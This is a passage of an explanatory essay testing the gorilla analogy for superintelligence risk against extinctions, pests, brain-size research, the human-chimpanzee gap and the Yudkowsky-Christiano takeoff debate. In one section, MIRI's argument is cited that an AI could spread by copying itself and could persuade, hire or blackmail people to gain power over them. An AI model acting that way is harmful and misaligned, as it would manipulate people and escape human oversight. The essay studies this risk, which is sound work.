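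The tourists who pay for the guards can also infect gorillas with human diseases, and humans alone decide whether the income is worth that risk. *Lack of Rule-Adherence During Mountain Gorilla Tourism Encounters* warns that visitors to Uganda's Bwindi forest endanger gorillas by breaking the rules meant to prevent infection.

### Extinct giants and the animals that replaced them

Humans were probably deciding the fate of large animals long before they built roads into gorilla forests. Mammoths, giant ground sloths and many other large mammals died out during the late Quaternary, a period that includes the last ice age. Researchers have long argued over whether humans or the climate caused these extinctions, because both were changing the environment at the time.

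If climate change caused the extinctions, they should be most severe where the climate changed most, whereas if humans caused them, they should follow human arrival and be most severe where animals had no previous experience of humans. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) tested both predictions country by country. The study included every mammal species of at least 10 kilograms known to have disappeared worldwide, or from a whole continent, between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. The severity of the losses closely tracked the history of hominins (humans and their extinct relatives).

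A later review, *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*, finds the same pattern. Losses were severe where *Homo sapiens* was the first hominin to arrive, and more moderate in Africa and southern Asia, where animals had lived alongside hominins for much longer. In places with no earlier hominins, the well-dated extinctions always happened around or after the time *Homo sapiens* arrived. The review also cites direct evidence of hunting, including mammoth hunting in northern Siberia as early as 45,000 years ago.

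Australia is the most disputed case. *Climate change not to blame for late Quaternary megafauna extinctions in Australia* analysed the ages of 659 fossils and found no link between the extinctions and how dry or variable the climate was. van der Kaars, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Humans rather than climate the primary cause of Pleistocene megafaunal extinction*, also blame humans. But the first paper estimates that the animals disappeared across Australia about 13,500 years after people arrived, which doesn't suggest rapid slaughter. Light hunting over thousands of years could still have wiped out slow-breeding animals. The case against humans is circumstantial, since it rests mostly on where and when species disappeared, but the match between human arrival and extinctions across several continents makes it strong.

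If that case is right, people with stone tools and no governments were enough to wipe out animals many times their size. They may well have done it without noticing. Suppose hunters kill 3% of a herd each year and births can replace only 2%. The herd shrinks by about 1% a year, so after 20 years it is only about 18% smaller. No generation of hunters would need to intend or foresee an extinction.

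Farming later filled much of the land with animals that people wanted. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* discusses a widely cited estimate that the total mass of large land mammals, including humans and livestock, has risen about fourfold since before the extinctions, despite the loss of so many wild species. The estimated total rose from about 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. The paper stresses that the earlier figure is very uncertain. If wild herds were once larger than the estimate assumes, the increase has been smaller.

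Researchers also disagree about how much wild mammals weigh today. In *Reply to Santini et al*, Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defend their global estimate against a rival method, which gives 55 million tonnes for 158 species. They call the population sizes behind that figure unreasonably high, partly because about 85% of the weight comes from ten species. The disagreement matters less for the comparison with gorillas than for ecology, because eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms would weigh 400 million tonnes, about seven times even the higher estimate for those 158 species.

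These figures show how thoroughly people have turned land to their own purposes, but they cover only mammals, and humans have had much less success controlling insects and microbes. Human dominance doesn't always make a species rare, since cattle are numerous because people want beef and milk.

### Does dominance require a drive to dominate?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who then led AI research at Meta, argued on Twitter in 2023 that people who worry about AI make a basic mistake by "equating intelligence with dominance". Even among humans, he wrote, the smartest people are usually not in charge, and are not the ones who most want to be. He attributed the desire to dominate to evolution in hierarchical social species, such as humans, chimpanzees, baboons and wolves, and said that orangutans, which are clever but not social, lack it. He concluded that AI could become smarter than people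 and still serve them, much as a politician's staff may be smarter than the politician without wanting the job.

LeCun is probably right that intelligence doesn't by itself create a desire for rank, but such a desire isn't why gorillas depend on human decisions. Gorillas live in groups under dominant males, so they have plenty of the drive he describes, and it hasn't protected them from loggers. Wolves and baboons, his own examples, also have hierarchies, but humans still decide where wolves may live.

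The apes' decline also comes mostly from people seeking food or money, rather than from a wish to rule them. A company that plants oil palms wants to sell the oil, and it would clear the same land if no gorilla had ever lived there. Hunters who shoot gorillas for meat do intend to kill them, but they do it to eat or sell the meat.

Robbins and colleagues recorded how humans killed 26 of the closely monitored mountain gorillas. Three were caught in snares that poachers had set for other animals. Villagers or poachers killed eight for reasons such as taking gorillas for the pet trade, protecting crops or getting meat. Militias shot the other 15. These shootings are LeCun's best evidence, because a desire for power may well help explain why militias fight, but the militias wanted power over other humans, and the gorillas happened to live where the fighting was.

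His objection therefore doesn't defeat the claim about dominance, but it does count against the idea that a superintelligence would want to rule people simply because it was intelligent. Most of the harm to gorillas didn't involve a desire to rule them, so the comparison doesn't suggest that a superintelligence would have such a desire.

Another part of the objection still holds, because an agent harms others as a by-product only if it has aims of its own and wants the same resources they do. A being that wanted nothing from the forest would have no reason to cut it down. In the Central African surveys, gorillas are more common near people who have a taboo against eating them than near people who eat them, though the people who eat them are no smarter. What people wanted therefore helps explain where they emptied the forest of gorillas, while intelligence helps explain why they were able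 to.

Those who worry about AI can reply that almost any large project uses land, energy and materials, so a machine built to make paperclips, for example, could compete with people without any human-like drive. This is a good reply if the machine has a large-scale goal and acts on it, but that is Ngo's second premise, which the gorilla comparison doesn't establish. LeCun expects engineers to build AI without any wish to take over, though he doesn't explain how. Even if they succeeded, his example of a politician's staff would leave a problem. Staff who don't want their boss's job may still have strong views about policy, and they could end up making most of the decisions if the boss can no longer follow their work.

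## Do organisms that thrive without much intelligence refute the argument?

Gorillas are an easy case for the claim that smarter species control less intelligent ones, because they are large, few in number and slow to breed. Humans have had much more trouble with many organisms that have far less intelligence than a gorilla, or none at all. Critics of the comparison can point to organisms that harm people on a large scale and to animals that flourish even though people try to get rid of them.

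### Parasites, bacteria and viruses

A single-celled parasite causes malaria, and mosquitoes carry it from person to person. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimates 282 million cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024. About 95% of the deaths were in its African region, and most were among children under five, according to WHO's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). Deaths were up from 598,000 the year before (The ICIR, *Nigeria leads as global malaria deaths rise to 610,000*, 2026).

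Neither the parasite nor the mosquito can plan, but both evolve in response to what people do. A drug kills the parasites that are vulnerable to it and leaves the others to multiply. Two older malaria treatments, chloroquine and sulfadoxine-pyrimethamine, failed this way, and doctors replaced them with drugs based on artemisinin. Scientists have confirmed partial resistance to artemisinin in Eritrea, Rwanda, Uganda and Tanzania. Mosquitoes resist pyrethroids, the insecticides commonly used in bed nets, in 48 of the 53 countries that report on resistance. Some parasites have lost the gene for the protein that rapid tests detect, so an infected child can test negative.

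Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in the same way, and can do it quickly. Some divide every 20 minutes in ideal conditions, which makes 72 generations in a day. Humans would need 1,800 years for 72 generations, at 25 years per generation.

Viruses have a more mixed record. Measles killed about 72,000 people in 2025, which was 91% fewer than in 2000, mainly because of vaccination, according to Africanews' *Measles deaths hit historic low, WHO warns of vaccine gaps* (2026). But the virus infected nearly 10 million people that year, and 11 of the 59 countries with large or disruptive outbreaks had previously been free of it.

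### Rats and emus

In his talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words, 2016), which criticises Bostrom's book of the same name, the web developer Maciej Cegłowski uses animals to argue that intelligence brings less control than people assume. He says the physicist Stephen Hawking, who could barely move, could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier, however well he understood cats. Albert Einstein could have grabbed the cat, but his intelligence would have been little help. Cegłowski adds that even groups of people with modern technology can fail to control animals. In 1932, Australia sent soldiers with machine guns to kill emus that were damaging crops, and the emus scattered and got away.

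Cegłowski tells the emu story as a joke and credits the birds with "basic guerrilla tactics". The campaign consisted of a few soldiers with two machine guns, and the government soon gave up on it. It shows that a much smarter species can fail badly when it uses the wrong tool, but it is weak evidence of what humans could do to emus with more effort. In the nineteenth century, emus had already died out within decades of European settlement on Tasmania, Kangaroo Island and King Island, where they had far less room to escape than on the mainland.

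The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, answered the talk in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). MIRI argues that a single encounter proves little because repeated encounters favour "the more intelligent and adaptive party". People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. MIRI thinks people could probably engineer a disease to kill every rat if they weren't worried about the side effects. Its other example is a genetic modification that makes male mosquitoes father only sons, who inherit the gene and do the same. Eventually the population has too few females to survive.

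Evidence since then only partly supports this reply. According to WHO's *World Malaria Day 2026*, the number of countries where malaria is endemic fell from 108 in 2000 to 80 in 2024, and cases in the Greater Mekong region of South-East Asia have fallen by nearly 90% despite long-standing drug resistance. But malaria deaths have recently risen, and in April 2026 WHO listed genetically modified mosquitoes as still in development. MIRI's phrase "intelligent and adaptive" also combines two traits that don't always occur together. The malaria parasite has no intelligence but adapts extremely well, and repeated encounters with chloroquine favoured it.

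### Eradication, and how humans can lose ground

Humans have eradicated two diseases in the wild. WHO declared the end of smallpox in 1980, and international agencies declared the end of rinderpest, a virus that killed cattle, in 2011. Both viruses spread quickly, so spreading quickly isn't enough to make an organism invulnerable. But neither evolved a way around its vaccine, whereas malaria parasites have become resistant to one drug after another.

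The New World screwworm is a parasitic fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of warm-blooded animals. The United States eradicated it in 1966 by releasing huge numbers of sterile flies. This works because a female normally mates only once, so mating with a sterile male uses up her chance to breed. Suppose an area has 100 wild females and 100 wild males, and each fertile mating produces five surviving daughters and five surviving sons. Without intervention, the next generation would have 500 females. If officials release 900 sterile males in every generation, only one female in ten mates with a fertile male, and the next generation has 50 females. Sterile males now outnumber wild ones by 18 to 1, so the generation after that has about 13 females, and the next has about one.

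This campaign is a much better example of human intelligence than the one against the emus. Scientists found a weakness in the fly's behaviour, and the fly could not understand what they were doing. The campaign eventually extended through Mexico and Central America, and officials maintained a barrier in Panama to stop the fly from returning.

In 2023 the outbreak surged in Panama, and the fly spread north. By June 2026 Mexico had reported more than 29,000 cases since November 2024, according to FOX 7 Austin's *U.S. New World Screwworm cases rise to 20 as Texas outbreak expands* (2026). The first U.S. case of the outbreak was a three-week-old calf in Texas on 3 June. By 29 November officials had confirmed 191 infested animals in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, 104 of them in November alone, according to KEDT's *Screwworm cases surpass 190 in U.S. as November infestations surge* (2026). Officials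 are again releasing sterile flies. They ended a smaller outbreak in the Florida Keys in 2017, as The Fence Post's *HHS and USDA confirm singular traveler-associated new world screwworm case* (2025) notes.

The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization attributes the fly's return partly to increased animal movement, illegal livestock trade and gaps in disease surveillance. Human action and inaction therefore had a large influence on where the fly could live, even though hardly anybody wanted it back. People can control the screwworm, but only with constant effort, and that control can fail when governments don't coordinate or people smuggle livestock.

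### Why persistence is not control

Rats thrive despite people's efforts against them, but they don't dominate people. The number of rats in a city depends heavily on how people build sewers, store rubbish and pay for pest control, and rats have no say in this. They do well because human decisions, made mostly for other reasons, happen to suit them. The same is broadly true of emus, whose future in Australia depends on what people do with the land.

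Malaria is harder to dismiss, because it kills hundreds of thousands of people each year and affects where others can safely live. But it causes only about 1% of the roughly 60 million annual human deaths, and the parasite doesn't make decisions or direct what people do. Pathogens therefore show that an organism can be very dangerous without being intelligent, which is consistent with the claim that much greater intelligence would bring control.

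The counterexamples do more to weaken the prediction that a superintelligence would wipe humans out. If rats can survive among people who want them dead, perhaps humans could survive alongside a machine that had no use for them. But rats and microbes survive because they are small and numerous, breed fast and, in the case of microbes, evolve within months or years. Humans are large, take decades to raise a new generation, and could not evolve a defence in time. Still, eight billion people live in almost every climate, so in numbers and range humans are more like rats than gorillas. They would presumably be harder to eliminate than the few remaining mountain gorillas, but this would not give them any control over the machine.

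An AI might have some of the microbes' advantages. MIRI points out that software can expand onto more hardware by copying its code, and that one copy could quickly pass what it learned to the others. If numbers and rapid copying matter as much as the critics' examples suggest, these advantages should make people more worried about AI.

MIRI also argues that people are easier to influence than cats. They act on abstract ideas and chains of reasoning, so a system that could only write or talk might still persuade, hire or blackmail them. People's intelligence would help them understand what a superintelligence was doing, but it would also let the superintelligence influence them in ways that humans can't influence most animals.

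### Does the smarter animal win when humans are absent?

These replies defend the claim that humans dominate other animals, but they don't show that intelligence brings dominance in general. The forum essay *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* looks beyond humans to chimpanzees, which live alongside lions and leopards and are presumably smarter than both. But chimpanzees don't reshape the landscape for their own purposes, and the big cats quite often kill them. The essay's author, who admits to not being an expert, knows of no pattern in which smarter animals are safe from less intelligent ones, wipe out those that threaten them, or control the local ecosystem.

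A defender could answer that only a large gap in intelligence matters, and that chimpanzees are not much smarter than leopards. This answer works less well against AI Impacts' example of elephants and moths, because that gap is enormous. Elephants do affect moths when they push over trees, but they do this through their weight, and a less intelligent elephant would probably knock down just as many.

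In a comment below the essay, a reader suggests why the smarter animal often fails to win. The Hawk-Dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, models two animals that want the same thing, such as food worth *V*. A "Hawk" fights for the food and a "Dove" retreats from a fight. When two Hawks meet, one gains *V* and the other loses *C* through injury, so each gets (*V* − *C*)/2 on average. If *C* is greater than *V*, the share of Hawks in the population settles at *V*/*C*. With *V* = 2 and *C* = 10, 20% of the animals are Hawks.

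This result doesn't depend on cleverness. The reader adds that cleverness can even be a handicap in a similar contest, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver has visibly locked the steering wheel, a rational opponent's best response is to swerve and lose.

The model helps explain why a chimpanzee gains little by being smarter than a leopard. A fight could kill the chimpanzee, so it does better to avoid one. But the result depends on both sides being able to hurt each other. If *C* falls below *V*, fighting is always the better strategy. A hunter with a rifle faces very little risk from a gorilla, so he has little reason to avoid a fight. This suggests that intelligence became much more useful in conflicts once it made weapons possible, and another commenter puts the threshold there. A third objects that shelter and stored food mattered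 more, and that weapons came as a result.

### What brain size predicts

Biologists have tested a weaker claim, that animals with bigger brains are better at surviving. They usually compare species by relative brain size, which is how much larger or smaller a species' brain is than expected for its body size. This is only a rough measure of intelligence, but researchers can apply it to hundreds of species.

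Sol, Bacher and colleagues (2008), in *Brain Size Predicts the Success of Mammal Species Introduced into Novel Environments*, studied mammals that people had released outside their native range. Of more than 440 releases across 66 species, 343 (about 77%) established a lasting population. Species with larger brains relative to their body size succeeded more often, even after the researchers controlled for the number of animals released, how many habitats the species could use, and the tendency of related species to have similar results. Absolute brain size made no detectable difference. The number of animals released also strongly predicted success, which fits the idea that an invader can succeed through numbers as well as intelligence.

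Sol, Duncan and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 600 introductions of birds (*Big brains, enhanced cognition, and response of birds to novel environments*, 2005). Amiel, Tingley and Shine found it in amphibians and reptiles in six of seven regions of the world, all except Australasia (*Smart Moves*, 2011).

Other researchers have found no such link. *Patterns and Factors Influencing Parrot (Order: Psittaciformes) Success* reports that only the time since a parrot species was first introduced, not its relative brain size, predicted whether it would breed in the wild in the United States. In a study of 39 introduced fish species, fertility and parental care mattered but brain size didn't, according to Practical Fishkeeping's *Brain size not important for invasive species*. *Predictable evolution towards larger brains in birds colonizing oceanic islands* notes that the birds that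 naturally colonise remote islands include small-brained pigeons and rails as well as crows and parrots.

Large brains also have disadvantages. The human brain makes up about 2% of an adult's weight but uses nearly 20% of the body's energy, and guppies bred for larger brains had 19% fewer offspring than guppies bred for smaller ones. In *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals*, Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues (2016) asked whether the benefits of large brains outweigh such disadvantages today. They compared 474 mammal species and measured extinction risk by Red List status. They used path analysis, which estimates a network of causes and so can separate a direct effect of brain size from an indirect effect through breeding.

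The researchers found that larger brains had no direct effect on extinction risk, good or bad, across mammals as a whole. Larger brains increased the risk indirectly, because larger-brained species tend to have longer pregnancies, wean their young later and bear smaller litters. Among primates, larger brains also raised the risk directly. The sample contained too few rodents and bats to represent mammals evenly, and the method can't rule out causes that the researchers left out. But the result fits how slowly chimpanzees and gorillas recover from hunting. Stanford News' *Brain size might put mammals at extinction risk, Stanford research shows* describes a separate study of several hundred mammals that also linked larger brains relative to body size to greater danger, especially in small species.

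The prehistoric extinctions show the opposite pattern. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compares 291 living mammal species with 50 that died out in that period. The survivors' brains were on average 53% larger for their body size with an adjustment for differences between mammal orders, and 83% larger without it. If humans caused most of those extinctions, bigger brains may have helped animals cope with hunters who had stone tools. Bigger brains don't seem to offer much protection against roads, guns and plantations, but the two sets of results are hard to compare because one measures extinction and the other measures present risk.

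Even the most favourable of these studies measure whether a species survives in a new country, which is far less than dominating it. In the terms of the AI debate, they concern the returns to intelligence, or how much extra power or achievement a given increase in cognitive ability brings. Among non-human animals, these returns appear to be modest, dependent on circumstances and sometimes negative.

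### What the argument still needs

*Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* concludes that humans dominate because of some qualitative difference from other animals, and that being a bit smarter isn't enough. The author and several commenters favour the ability to accumulate knowledge over many generations as the explanation. A threshold like this, where a species either has an ability or lacks it, would explain why humans rule chimpanzees while chimpanzees don't rule leopards. The animal cases therefore don't refute the argument for worrying about AI, but they do rule out its simplest form, in which the smarter party wins because it is smarter.

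A defender of the argument then has to explain why AI would come to dominate humans as humans came to dominate other animals. Either AI must cross a threshold that humans have not reached, or being much further past the one humans have crossed must bring a comparable advantage. The essay says that this might happen in several ways, but that there is no reason to be 90% confident that it will.

MIRI argues that humans didn't evolve separate abilities for building submarines, designing drugs and studying particles, so a more general ability must lie behind all three. A machine that was better at science and engineering could therefore gain power as humans did, by inventing things its rivals couldn't. This argument is more specific than an appeal to intelligence, and it fits the screwworm campaign well. But it doesn't establish how much power a machine would gain by being better at science than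 people who can already do it, and neither do the examples of the leopards and moths.

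## What do the small biological differences between humans and chimpanzees show?

The best-studied case of greater intelligence bringing power is the difference between humans and the other apes. Humans and chimpanzees have very similar DNA and similarly built brains, but only humans have travelled to the Moon. Some writers on AI infer that a modest improvement in a mind can enormously increase what it achieves. If so, a machine might not have to be much better designed than a human brain to gain the kind of power over people that people have over gorillas. This inference relies on the biological difference being small, and whether it is small depends on which differences one counts.

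### Counting the genetic differences

A genome is an organism's full set of DNA, which geneticists write as a string of letters using only four different letters. The human genome is about three billion letters long. *Initial sequence of the chimpanzee genome and comparison with the human genome* (Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium, 2005) compared 2.4 billion letters of the two genomes and found that 1.23% differed. Some of these letters also vary among humans or among chimpanzees. Excluding that variation, the difference between the species is about 1.06% or less.

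These figures count only the places where one letter has replaced another, but genomes also gain and lose stretches of DNA. The consortium found fewer insertions and deletions (about five million) than replaced letters (35 million), but a single insertion can be thousands of letters long. In *Comparing the human and chimpanzee genomes*, Varki and Altheide added roughly 90 million inserted or deleted letters to the 35 million replaced ones and put the difference at about 4%. The US National Human Genome Research Institute reported the same result as 96% identity in its press release, *New Genome Comparison Finds Chimps, Humans Very Similar at the DNA Level* (2005).

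All of these comparisons used incomplete genomes. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) reports nearly complete genomes for six ape species, including repetitive stretches that earlier methods could not piece together. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome had no simple one-to-one match in the genome it was compared with. This range covers comparisons among several species, so it doesn't mean that humans are 27% different from chimpanzees. Some of the mismatch also reflects how hard it is to match repetitive DNA.

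| What the researchers counted | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced letters, leaving out variation within each species | 1.06% or less | Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium |
| All replaced letters | 1.23% | Chimpanzee Sequencing and Analysis Consortium |
| Replaced letters plus all insertions and deletions | About 4% | Varki and Altheide |
| DNA without a simple one-to-one match, across ape species | 12.5–27.3% | Yoo and colleagues |

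The measured difference also depends on the method used to line up the DNA letters. *MUMmer4*, a paper about a program for comparing genomes, reports a difference of 1.93%, compared with the consortium's 1.23%, probably because the program matched 16% more DNA and counted more of the small insertions and deletions.

These percentages don't measure how much the differences matter. Most of the differences spread by chance, and the consortium expected only a minority to have important effects. The typical human protein differs from its chimpanzee counterpart by two amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and 29% of the proteins are identical. But a few changes may have had large effects on the brain. Yoo and colleagues list several human-specific genes that researchers have linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including *SRGAP2C* and *NOTCH2NL*.

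A small change can also have a large effect by altering the timing of growth. The brain's neurons come from a pool of founder cells, which first multiply by splitting in two. Each extra round of splitting doubles the pool, so two extra rounds would produce four times as many founder cells. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that small changes in how genes regulate growth before birth may have contributed to the size of the human brain in this way. A 1% difference between two genomes is therefore not enough to predict whether the animals' brains will be nearly identical or very different.

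### A scaled-up primate brain

The human brain is about three times the size of other great apes' brains, according to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, and some writers put it at four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But size is only a rough guide to the number of neurons, because neuron density varies greatly between species.

The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count neurons by dissolving brain tissue into an even mixture and counting the cell nuclei in a sample. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reports that humans have about 86 billion neurons on average, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer that is important for planning and language. The figure for the cortex is less certain, because three studies found averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion, and some people had at least twice as many as others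 in the same study. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* puts the total for the whole human brain at about three times that of gorillas and orangutans.

Herculano-Houzel concludes that the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. It weighs about as much as a primate brain with 86 billion neurons should, and its cortex has about the share of those neurons expected in a primate. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, which she co-wrote, describes the human brain as remarkable only in its total number of neurons, which is higher than in any other primate.

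The total number of neurons can't explain everything, because elephants have more than humans. Where the neurons are evidently matters too. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, three times the human average. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, well under half the number in the human cortex alone.

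Some evidence also suggests that the human brain isn't simply a larger version of a chimpanzee's. The prefrontal cortex is important for planning, and *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann in which it made up nearly 30% of the human neocortex but only 17% of the chimpanzee's. Herculano-Houzel counted neurons by dissolving brains, which destroys their wiring, so her counts can't show whether human neurons connect in a better way.

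### Yudkowsky's argument for steep returns

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the evolution of the human brain to argue about the future of AI in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). His inference runs roughly as follows:

1. Human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and their overall anatomy is much the same.
2. Natural selection, which has no foresight, produced the difference within a few million years.
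3. Throughout that time, larger brains and better thinking continued to bring worthwhile benefits.
4. Humans can do things that no number of chimpanzees could do.
5. So fairly modest improvements to a mind can bring very large gains, and nothing suggests that this stops at the human level.

The claim about continuing benefits needs the most support. Yudkowsky begins by noting that the brain uses a lot of energy. If extra energy did more for survival and reproduction in the immune system than in the brain, individuals with smaller brains and stronger immune systems would have more offspring. Over time, selection should therefore shift energy between the two until extra energy would help about equally in either.

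Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring, so that it can do the same work with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If additional thinking were worth very little, the brain should shrink and the body should use the saved energy elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares this to a household that already has enough light, and so spends less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs. But the brains of human ancestors grew. He concludes that better wiring made additional brain tissue more valuable, just as people who want more light may spend more on it when lighting gets cheaper.

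He also argues that if every improvement had been much harder to evolve than the one before, progress should have slowed dramatically, but he reads the fossil record as showing that brain size rose at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Other species should also have nearly caught up. For example, if full grammar had been far harder to evolve than simple speech, chimpanzees would have had plenty of time to evolve simple speech while human ancestors were still evolving grammar. Yet only one species has language and science, whereas millions of species are poisonous and none is far ahead of all the others.

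Selection for intelligence may have become much stronger as human ancestors relied more on their brains, which could have hidden a fall in the benefit of each improvement. Yudkowsky answers with a standard result from population genetics. A mutation that increases its bearer's reproductive success by a small fraction *s* has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. Spreading through a population of *N* takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations.

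For example, in a population of 10,000, a mutation with a 1% advantage has a 2% chance of spreading to everybody, which takes about 1,840 generations, or 46,000 years at 25 years per generation. With an advantage of 0.01%, the chance is only 0.02% and spreading takes about 4.6 million years. Yoo and colleagues estimate that the human and chimpanzee lineages separated 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago, so a mutation this weak would have needed most of the available time. If the benefit of each improvement had fallen that low, human brains would hardly have continued to evolve.

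This is a good argument that intelligence kept helping human ancestors reproduce. It is weaker evidence about how much smarter each change made them, because a slight improvement in thinking can greatly increase reproductive success. Yudkowsky mentions sexual selection as an example. If everyone wants the cleverest available mate, being slightly cleverer than one's rivals is a large advantage, but a machine trying to solve a scientific problem doesn't benefit in this way.

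He also acknowledges that there is little data. All the most impressive gains come from one species, and he thinks the fourfold increase in brain size shows very little about the exact size of the returns.

### Which step was steep?

The comparison with chimpanzees combines two relationships. A change in the brain produced a difference in cognitive ability, which in turn produced a difference in power. The overall result was enormous, but it could have come about in more than one way.

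The change in the brain may have made humans vastly better at thinking, with their power growing roughly in proportion. Or it may have made them only somewhat better at thinking, but that was enough to bring them vast power. The returns to intelligence are steep only in the second case, where an AI only somewhat smarter than people might be able to dominate them. In the first case, an AI would need a very large lead, though a fairly small improvement in its design might provide one.

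We can't distinguish between these possibilities by comparing genomes or neuron counts, because those measure neither ability nor power. Yudkowsky thinks the gap in ability may be huge. He also takes seriously the possibility that much of humanity's power came from a one-time gain, when people became able to pass on and build up knowledge.

People also disagree about what improved in the brain. Herculano-Houzel suggests that human abilities may simply reflect the number of neurons, while Yudkowsky thinks that most of the improvement was in how the brain processes information. He reasons that the size of an organ can change quickly under strong selection, so if a larger brain had been enough, human ancestors would have developed these abilities much sooner. If Herculano-Houzel is right, the analogous step for AI would be to run a similar system on a few times as much hardware, whereas Yudkowsky's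 view implies that somebody would have to find a better design, which is harder to predict.

Yudkowsky's example of the mathematician John von Neumann fits his own view better. Von Neumann's brain was apparently about the normal size, but he achieved far more in science than most people do. Small differences between brains can evidently have a large effect on scientific work. However, von Neumann advised governments and did not run one, which fits LeCun's observation that the smartest people are usually not in charge.

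### Neanderthals

Neanderthals are evidence against attributing human power to brain size. Their brains were about as large as those of modern humans, and Yudkowsky notes that they may have been larger. But they built no cities, and they died out around 40,000 years ago, after *Homo sapiens* had spread into Europe and Asia.

Yudkowsky concludes that selection for larger brains was not strong in very recent evolutionary history. He accepts that either the benefits of extra thinking or the gains from extra brain tissue may have levelled off considerably by then. This concession is significant because it means the fossil record doesn't show steep returns all the way up to the present human level. His argument is strongest for the earlier millions of years, when brains were still growing.

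Childbirth may also explain why brains stopped growing. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, so a larger brain might have been useful but too dangerous for the mother, a limit that doesn't apply to a data centre. Yudkowsky doubts that this explains everything, since some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived.

A defender of steep returns could reply that skulls preserve the size of a brain but not its wiring. *Homo sapiens* might have had a slightly better brain of the same size, and that could have been decisive. But the main evidence for the better brain would then be that *Homo sapiens* survived, which is the same circularity that threatened Ngo's definition of intelligence. *Homo sapiens* also lived by hunting and gathering for most of its history, so its later rise must have depended heavily on something other than a new kind of brain, and accumulated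 culture is the obvious candidate.

### What was evolution selecting for?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the most influential objection to Yudkowsky's argument in his 2018 post *Takeoff speeds*. He accepts that humans achieved far more than chimpanzees after fairly simple changes, but he doesn't think this shows that AI will improve as suddenly.

Christiano's explanation is that chimpanzees were not mainly selected for the abilities that later made humans so powerful. Ngo quotes this argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* and calls it the "changing selection pressures argument". A chimpanzee has to find food, raise young and deal with its group. Science, technology and the accumulation of culture help very little with this, so it would not be surprising if simple changes could make chimpanzees much better at them. Once such abilities began to help human ancestors survive,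 selection favoured them and they improved quickly.

Dog breeding is a rough parallel. Suppose a kennel has bred dogs for coat colour for a century and then starts breeding for speed. The dogs will probably become much faster within a few generations, because the easy improvements are still available. We could infer little from this about how much progress a kennel that had always bred for speed would make next year.

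AI developers try to make every system useful, so they should find the easy improvements as they go along. Christiano therefore expects usefulness to grow fairly continuously, with weaker systems transforming the world before very powerful ones arrive. He predicts that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" scenario would be very fast by historical standards.

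Yudkowsky replies that evolution was not selecting for science in humans either. People evolved while making stone axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, and the same brains could also design nuclear reactors. He thinks chimpanzees can't design reactors because their intelligence isn't general enough. On his account, natural selection produced a small change that improved performance in a huge range of areas at once, including many that had never affected survival. If such changes exist, AI developers might find one too. He adds that Christiano gives reasons why the case of evolution might not apply to AI, but then treats smooth progress as the default without independent evidence.

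Christiano and Yudkowsky can both accept that simple changes to a chimpanzee-like ancestor had dramatic effects. A commenter in *Are there simple changes to chimps* asks how else humans could have evolved, and argues that the real issue is whether AI developers would overlook changes like these. Christiano's argument seems convincing for improvements that developers already know how to look for, but less so for ones nobody has thought of, because trying hard to make AI useful doesn't guarantee finding every important idea early. Yudkowsky has conceded that current training methods learn relatively shallow patterns across many subjects, and so may follow a somewhat more gradual path than evolution did.

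Christiano has also granted that his objection is weaker for differences among humans, such as that between von Neumann and an average person. Human evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability than chimpanzee evolution did, and people still differ greatly in scientific achievement.

Their dispute is mainly about how suddenly AI would overtake people. This matters less for the gorilla comparison than it may seem, because gorillas depend on human decisions whether the human lead opened up over a thousand years or a million. A gradual rise would give people more time to react, which the gorillas' ancestors could not usefully do. But Christiano's objection does not imply that the eventual gap would be small, or that people would remain in control once it existed.

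### Smooth and abrupt progress in AI

Researchers can now measure how AI improves instead of inferring it from the differences between humans and chimpanzees. The organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the best systems' scores have risen steadily. Progress on individual tests can be much more abrupt. For example, scores jumped in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, which gives AI systems unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions.

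Steady improvement in a skill can produce sudden jumps in performance. Suppose a puzzle takes ten steps and a single mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 50% of the time will solve only about 0.1% of such puzzles. At 70% per step it will solve about 3%, at 90% about 35%, and at 97% about 74%. Somebody who saw only the final scores might think the system had suddenly acquired a new ability, when it had just become more reliable at each step.

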